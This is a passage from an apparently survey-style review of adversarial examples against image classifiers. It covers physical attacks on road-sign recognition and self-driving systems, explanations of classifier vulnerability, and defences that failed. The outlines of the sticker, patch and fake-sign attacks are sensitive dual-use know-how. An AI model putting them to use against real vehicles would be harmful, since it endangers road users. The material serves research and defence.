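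Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum to this search by estimating the gradient at the direction that earlier steps are heading toward. Their method used queries more efficiently than 13 others on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but they call the number of queries a major obstacle to practical use. Budgets of fewer than 100 queries are particularly difficult. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the usual starting directions are often too far from the boundary to refine with so few queries.

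Query counts for the two routes are not directly comparable. Papernot and colleagues used 800 labels to train a substitute that could produce attacks on any number of digits, while a query attack needs new queries for each image.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations still fool a network when it sees the image through a camera. They printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped photos to Inception v3, the network they had built the attacks against. They did not adjust the attacks for the printer or the camera. Each row of the table covers about 100 randomly chosen pictures at ε = 16 brightness levels.

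| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps to the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that fooled the classifier most often with digital images fooled it least often with printed ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that its repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values. Changing the brightness or contrast had little effect on any of the attacks, but blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated ones.

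*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes repeating the experiment with a newer phone and finding that printing destroyed even the fast method's perturbations. When the researchers computed the loss from the network's predictions on the photographed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. This suggests that perturbations had failed when printed because attackers had not accounted for the printer and camera.

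### The moving-camera objection and expectation over transformation

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that because a car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles, the car would still recognise an altered stop sign in most frames. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels each object in a scene, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole picture. They altered pictures of stop signs so that YOLO would miss the signs, printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed the prints. Printing and photographing undid 32% of the successful iterated attacks at half a metre and 86% at 1.5 metres.

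The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs. The fast method worked better from further away against a separate traffic-sign classifier, reducing recognition to 23% of the normal rate at 1.5 metres but only to 70% at half a metre. Lu and colleagues also used only attacks designed for a single fixed image, and they asked whether anyone could build an example that worked under most viewing conditions.

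Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one picture, it attacks the average over a distribution T of the ways in which a camera might see the object:

maximise over x′: E over t ∼ T of [log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original, x′ the altered version and y the label the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of distance or lighting. d measures how different the two versions look, in a colour space designed to match human perception, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so at each step they draw a new sample of transformations and follow the average gradient over it.

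For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. For a given viewpoint, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant. The attacker can therefore pass the gradient back through the renderer to the surface colours.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that Inception v3 was meant to classify as a rifle and a baseball it was meant to classify as an espresso. They included camera noise and the printer's colour errors among the transformations. Across 100 photographs of each object from varied viewpoints, the network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82%, as another wrong class in 16% and as a turtle in 2%. The corresponding figures for the baseball were 59%, 31% and 10%. The network classified unaltered copies correctly every time. The attack needed the network's weights, and a wider range of transformations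 generally required a larger change to the object. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), expectation over transformation has become the standard way to build physical attacks.

### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked real stop signs with black and white stickers. They also averaged over viewing conditions, but used photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as artificial transformations. A mask restricted the changes to a few patches on the sign, and a term in the loss penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first computed a perturbation for the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes, and looked at where it was concentrated.

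"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested stickers on a stop sign against two classifiers trained for the study. The first recognised 17 kinds of American sign, and the stickers were meant to make it read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. It did so in all 15 stationary positions, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. In video filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 mph from about 250 feet away, it reported the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On the second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, a different set of stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

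These rates depend partly on the researchers having cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, a step that a real car would have to do for itself. With semi-random crops that still contained most of the sign, success fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A reply from the Illinois group, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), used data shared by Eykholt's group to show that the stickers did not fool standard detectors, which find the sign themselves.

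That defence soon failed, when *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) showed that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, could be fooled, including with physical objects. The attacks needed large perturbations.

### Adversarial patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not limit themselves to small changes. Their attack replaces part of the picture with a conspicuous printed patch. They trained the patch with a form of expectation over transformation that also averages over background images and positions, so the attacker does not need to know what else will be in the scene. In their best-known demonstration, the VGG16 network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

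Brown and colleagues had trained that patch on five networks at once, including VGG16. A patch trained on four networks also transferred to a fifth, but generally had to be larger, and against an independent phone app it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest that the attack exploits the fact that each image gets only one label, so the network has to pick the most prominent object. They expected an object detector to report a toaster and still find the banana.

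Viewpoint still limits such patches. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from photographs and rendered patched objects from many viewpoints. In seven scenes where they also took physical photographs, the overall success rate was almost the same in the renderings as in the photographs. Patches that worked from the view they were built for often failed outside a narrow range of views, although averaging over viewpoints during training widened that range.

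### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. It presents this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, describes a broader test with less alarming results. Researchers drove four recent car models past altered stop and speed-limit signs at 5 mph. They used three published methods for hiding signs, including Eykholt's, and built the attacks on public detectors, hoping they would transfer to the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, one of which used Eykholt's method, worked every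 time, and both affected stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues think memory is one reason the attacks failed. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose a car has ten independent opportunities to detect a sign. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it all ten times. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of working each time has a 65% chance of working at least once. However, memory can't explain all the failures, because the car without it resisted every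 attack and two attacks fooled one of the cars that had it.

Fake signs have since succeeded more often. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. The patterns succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, and in 97% of tests on the commercial systems of two car brands. In a separate evaluation of a whole driving system, the patterns triggered an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

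A detection error does not always change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. Newer planners that go directly from sensor data to a path may be more vulnerable to attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a physical-style patch raised the rate at which one such planner came unsafely close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The test used recorded driving data, not cars on a road.

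### Criticism of the norm ball

Most image attacks and defences assume that the attacker must stay inside a norm ball, the set of images within ε of the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers who study such a rule for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real attacker to whom it applies. Brown and colleagues had similarly argued, when presenting their patch, that an attacker may have no reason to hide the change because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that someone who does notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

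A second criticism is that "real attackers don't compute gradients." Apruzzese and colleagues summed up their work with industry this way after they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to attack a real system, as *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect network intrusions, arguing that outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily query it, and that simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical.

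*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could still follow much the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best. Gradients therefore mainly save the researcher time in finding weaknesses that such an attacker might find more slowly.

The norm ball is usually defended as a simple, precisely defined test case that lets researchers compare results and that a robust model should at least pass. How far this defence holds depends on the attacker. Someone who can edit an image file freely can make every change in the ball, so a model that fails inside the ball is not safe from them. Someone who can only put stickers on a stop sign cannot make most of those changes, so the same failure shows much less about the danger on the road. Passing the test does not rule out either attack, because a patch or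 a sticker can change a few pixels by far more than ε.

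## Why small perturbations change a classifier's answer

Gradient attacks find errors close to an image, but they don't explain why a network with high test accuracy makes so many of them. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2013 and have tested predictions from most of them.

### Pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples fill tiny pockets in the space of images. These pockets would be so improbable that test images never fall in them, yet almost every image would have one nearby, much as every real number has rational numbers close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn this analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, correctly when they are irrational and wrongly when they are rational. A number drawn at random is irrational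 with probability 1, so the classifier passes every random test. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues examined the shape of the error regions by moving an MNIST digit along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and recording the network's scores. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the network gave wrong answers across a wide, unbroken range of ε.

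The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is also evidence against the idea that these examples lie in scattered pockets, since two networks with their own pockets should rarely agree on the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial images against a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

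Szegedy's own measurements support the same conclusion. A linear classifier, which has flat boundaries and therefore no pockets, misclassified every training digit after an average change of 0.062 per pixel. Two deeper networks did so after average changes of 0.058 and 0.065.

### Linearity and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed these errors to linearity, which lets many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. Designers choose nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train. This near-linearity would explain why a single gradient step is often enough to change the classifier's answer. It could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, if networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task.

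If this account is right, strongly nonlinear models should resist these perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only near a stored centre. At ε = 0.25 it still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. But such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions well. They also tested whether the errors were specific to individual networks and would average out across several. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when they designed the attack against the whole ensemble.

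Tanay and Griffin raise three objections to linearity as a full explanation:

- The effect of a perturbation on a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. To fool it on 99% of the digits they needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.
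- Some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images with random noise on the left and solid black or white on the right. The trained classifier ignored the noise, and the only way to change its answer was to turn the black half white or the white half black, which a person would also notice.
- The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7. Those that fool deep networks on ImageNet look like faint noise.

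The enlargement test has a weakness, because stretching a picture adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours. The test still shows that a large number of pixels is not enough on its own to make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations.

Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the decision boundary is tilted. Images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on this sheet yet lie so close to it that a small perturbation moves an image off the sheet and across the boundary. Training does little to prevent this, because tilting the boundary along a direction in which images hardly vary has almost no effect on accuracy. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt.

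*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly errors increase with the perturbation size, ε. For small ε, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to ε, with fitted exponents between 0.9 and 1.3 for the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. This held for linear models, large ImageNet networks and even a network that had memorised randomly shuffled MNIST labels. Every ImageNet model lost 10 to 25 percentage points at ε = 0.2, which is a fifth of one brightness level and too small a change for an ordinary image file to record.

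They explain the pattern by the gap between a network's two highest scores. A small perturbation closes this gap at a nearly constant rate, so the budget needed to fool the network on an image is approximately

ε ≈ (highest score − second-highest score) / (rate at which the gap closes).

If small gaps of every size are about equally common, doubling ε doubles the number of images whose gap the attacker can close. Cubuk and colleagues conclude that small gaps are the main cause, rather than depth or high dimension. Their formula explains well which images fail first and why the curve has its shape, but it doesn't explain why such tiny pixel changes close the gap so fast.

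### The geometry of many dimensions

Other arguments concern the space the images occupy and apply to any classifier. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data with known correct answers. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

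They then ran projected gradient descent and moved each point back onto its own sphere after every step, so its correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same kind of network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

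Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate. If a model is right on a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size has the least area close to it. On a sphere this shape is a cap around one pole, so errors stay furthest from other points when they all lie in a cap.

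On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins 0.98 above the equator, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, and a 1% cap begins about 0.10 above it. If the cap contains the points a model misclassifies, the model would have to reduce its error rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 600,000 to double that height. Three quite different networks came close to the theoretical limit on how far errors can lie from most points at a given error rate, so on this task only a lower error rate could move the errors further away.

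Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of MNIST would allow much greater robustness than the network achieved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

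When applied to random noise, the argument needs no assumption about the images, because the researcher chooses the noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, where the noise has standard deviation σ. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.1, the noise vector has a length of about 39, but the nearest error is typically no more than 0.23 from a noisy copy. These errors are not necessarily near the clean photograph.

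Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images as points in a cube, with every pixel between 0 and 1. They proved that for any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube, a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

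U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 28 for an MNIST digit.

Real classes are far more concentrated, which makes U enormous. If each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph stayed within half of its range, U would be at least 2 to the power 150,528, and the theorem could guarantee an adversarial example only at a distance of about 129, a third of the cube's diagonal. Real classes have more complicated shapes, but the calculation shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as classes become concentrated. The guarantee is also weak for L-infinity budgets, and a classifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid it.

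Shafahi and colleagues discuss these limits and call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm. They also proved that replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if ε grows in proportion to the image's length. They found CIFAR-10 photographs much easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to about the same number of values, and attributed this to the photographs' greater variety. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that the impossibility results proved by then apply to specific distributions, which do not include those that generate images or voices.

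Untrained networks can also have adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves this for various convolutional networks with random weights, using an isoperimetric inequality for rotations.

### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many perturbations change something that helps predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network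 for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as the target.
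4. Label the image with the target class. To a person, a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the original network, the new one should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a reduced ImageNet |
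|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its accuracies are the lowest. When a fixed rule assigns the new labels, an image's visible content also predicts its new label, but that same content predicts the wrong class for the test images. A network that relied on visible shape would have learned to call dogs cats. The new network must have learned enough from the perturbations to outweigh the misleading visible content.

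The researchers also tried to remove non-robust features. They started from a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it had learned from attacks generated against it. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the network's last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a new network good accuracy and some robustness. When they started from an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

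This account explains transfer without requiring networks to be linear. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features fools all of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images they had built with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

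The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. In one, Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations designed not to transfer between networks and found that a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to be quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are enough to cause vulnerability.

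Gabriel Goh asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, and found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. They cannot explain the fixed-rule result, where robust features favour the wrong answer. Eric Wallace argued that the experiment is a special case of learning from a model's mistakes, since a new network can also learn something useful from unaltered images that a model has labelled wrongly. The wrong labels also carry information about what the first model learned, so the accuracies are weaker evidence for a distinct kind of feature in the data.

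### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

A network is safe from small changes if its output varies slowly. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of L2 change in the input. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on this constant for each layer of AlexNet. The bounds for the eight layers with weights multiply to about 790,000, so they would allow a change to grow by that factor, even without counting the normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small upper bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

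Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound in the other direction. Take n training examples with d input values each, scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

√(nd / p).

About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels of n training examples, but a smooth fit needs about nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, n is 60,000 and nd is about 47 million. A model that fit those labels with only 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, up to a constant factor. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes.

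The theorem requires noisy labels, parameters of limited size and inputs from a distribution that satisfies an isoperimetric inequality, such as a Gaussian. Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so their effective d is probably below 784. The theorem gives only a necessary condition for smoothness. It explains why a small model that memorises its data cannot be smooth, but a model with enough parameters may still be rough, because ordinary training does not optimise for smoothness.

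### Features that share neurons

Work from 2025 looks for the cause in how networks store features. A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. If it represents more features than it has neurons, which interpretability researchers call superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. If a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target's activation rises by 1.

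Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small models that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data made the models pack in more of them, and the models generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the models pack in fewer features.

In ResNet18, a full-sized network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild the network's activations from a few features at a time, and these worked better on more robust versions of the network. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition because they know of no other explanation. This is weaker evidence than their experiments on small models provide.

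In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features to predict attacks. In small linear networks, they derived the best perturbation from the directions of the features and compared it with the one projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When they gave the network one dimension for every class, all 1,000 attacks failed.

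They also tested whether attacks made for one network would transfer to another. When the inputs in the training data were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations among the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 in networks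 without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together because they cover different parts of the problem. Linearity explains how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output, while non-robust features explain why some directions lead to a particular wrong label in several networks at once. Superposition describes how the network may store those directions. The shortage of parameters in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also fits with superposition, since packing features tightly lets a network with limited capacity represent more of them. The geometric bounds hold for every classifier that meets their assumptions, but on real images other causes could still account for much of the vulnerability.

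The pocket and linearity explanations conflict because they imply different shapes for the error regions. The evidence favours the broad regions that linearity implies, but the pocket explanation is right that natural images almost never fall in them. Researchers also disagree about how much the input's dimension matters. Goodfellow et al. and Gilmer et al. give it a central role, while both Tanay and Griffin and Shafahi et al. used enlarged images of digits to show that adding pixels without adding variety need not make a task harder to solve robustly.

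A third disagreement is about where brittleness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as non-robust based on the data and the perturbations the attacker is allowed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each network encodes it. Gorton and Lewis similarly reinterpret the relabelling experiment, suggesting that perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. Networks with random weights and the network that memorised shuffled labels are also vulnerable, though they learned nothing that predicts real labels, so useful features in the data cannot be the only cause.

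### Comparing networks with people

Perturbations built to fool networks can also affect people who see a picture only briefly, which suggests that people are at least slightly sensitive to some of the patterns networks rely on. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using perturbations of up to 32 brightness levels that fooled several networks at once. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, and chose between two classes. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so a simple loss of image quality can't explain the effect. When the picture belonged to neither class, the perturbation shifted their choices towards the class it targeted.

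In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial changes can influence people's choices even when they can look for as long as they like. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, including when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels. People seem to share some of the networks' sensitivity, but the bias was small, whereas similar changes can reverse a network's answer.

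Some earlier experiments suggested that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might choose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

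The four classifiers each matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target them, while the majority view of other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers in each comparison agreed with the person. However, a classifier that responded to the pictures as people do would have matched their choices well over half the time, and none did.

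Seventeen other robust classifiers, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, avoid this problem. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the seventeen, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more closely with people.

These classifiers had all been trained to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255, and the generated pictures were not close copies of natural images. Adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only within the perturbation budget around each training image, and it does not directly determine where class boundaries lie further away. Reznik and colleagues add that individual people may have comparable blind spots, which are hard to find because an experimenter cannot easily optimise a picture against one person's judgements.

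## Defences that failed and how robustness came to be tested

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and most failed soon after publication, often for the same reason. A white-box attack follows the gradient of the loss to find inputs that the network misclassifies. A defence can make that gradient useless while leaving those inputs just as close to the original image. The attack then fails to find them, so the network looks robust.

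Suppose a defender multiplies all of a network's scores by 100 before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so every existing adversarial example still works. But if the correct label led a wrong one by 5 points, it now leads by 500. The wrong label's probability falls from about 0.7% to about 10⁻²¹⁷, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks with that probability, so the computer rounds it to zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image.

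### Defensive distillation

The first prominent defence to fail did almost exactly this, although its designers had something else in mind. Distillation is a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network of the same size. Their version relies on a temperature T in the softmax function:

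probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the network's score for label i. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure is:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A 7 that looks a little like a 1 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a new network on those probabilities, again at T = 100.
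4. Use the new network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to produce a smoother network, whose output would change less when the image changed slightly. They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and the gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

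The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attacks had failed. Training at T = 100 divides the scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1 the scores are no longer divided, and the gradients vanish.

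Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. Their attack then produced the label they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

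The stronger algorithm that Carlini and Wagner published a month later uses the scores directly and succeeded every time against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average L2 change it needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values is still only about three brightness levels for each. The fast gradient sign method kept failing against distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner had corrected the scores, and they could not explain why.

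### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know that a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew the detector's weights, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

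To fool the classifier and the detector together, Carlini and Wagner often treated the detector as an extra label. If D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm, they gave the extra label a score of

(D(x) + 1) × (highest ordinary score).

This score is the highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An attack that gives the target label the highest score therefore evades the detector too. One detector, which read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, had caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attacks, but also flagged 28% of unaltered images. When Carlini and Wagner also targeted the detector, they fooled both it and the classifier. The average L2 change rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes were still invisible.

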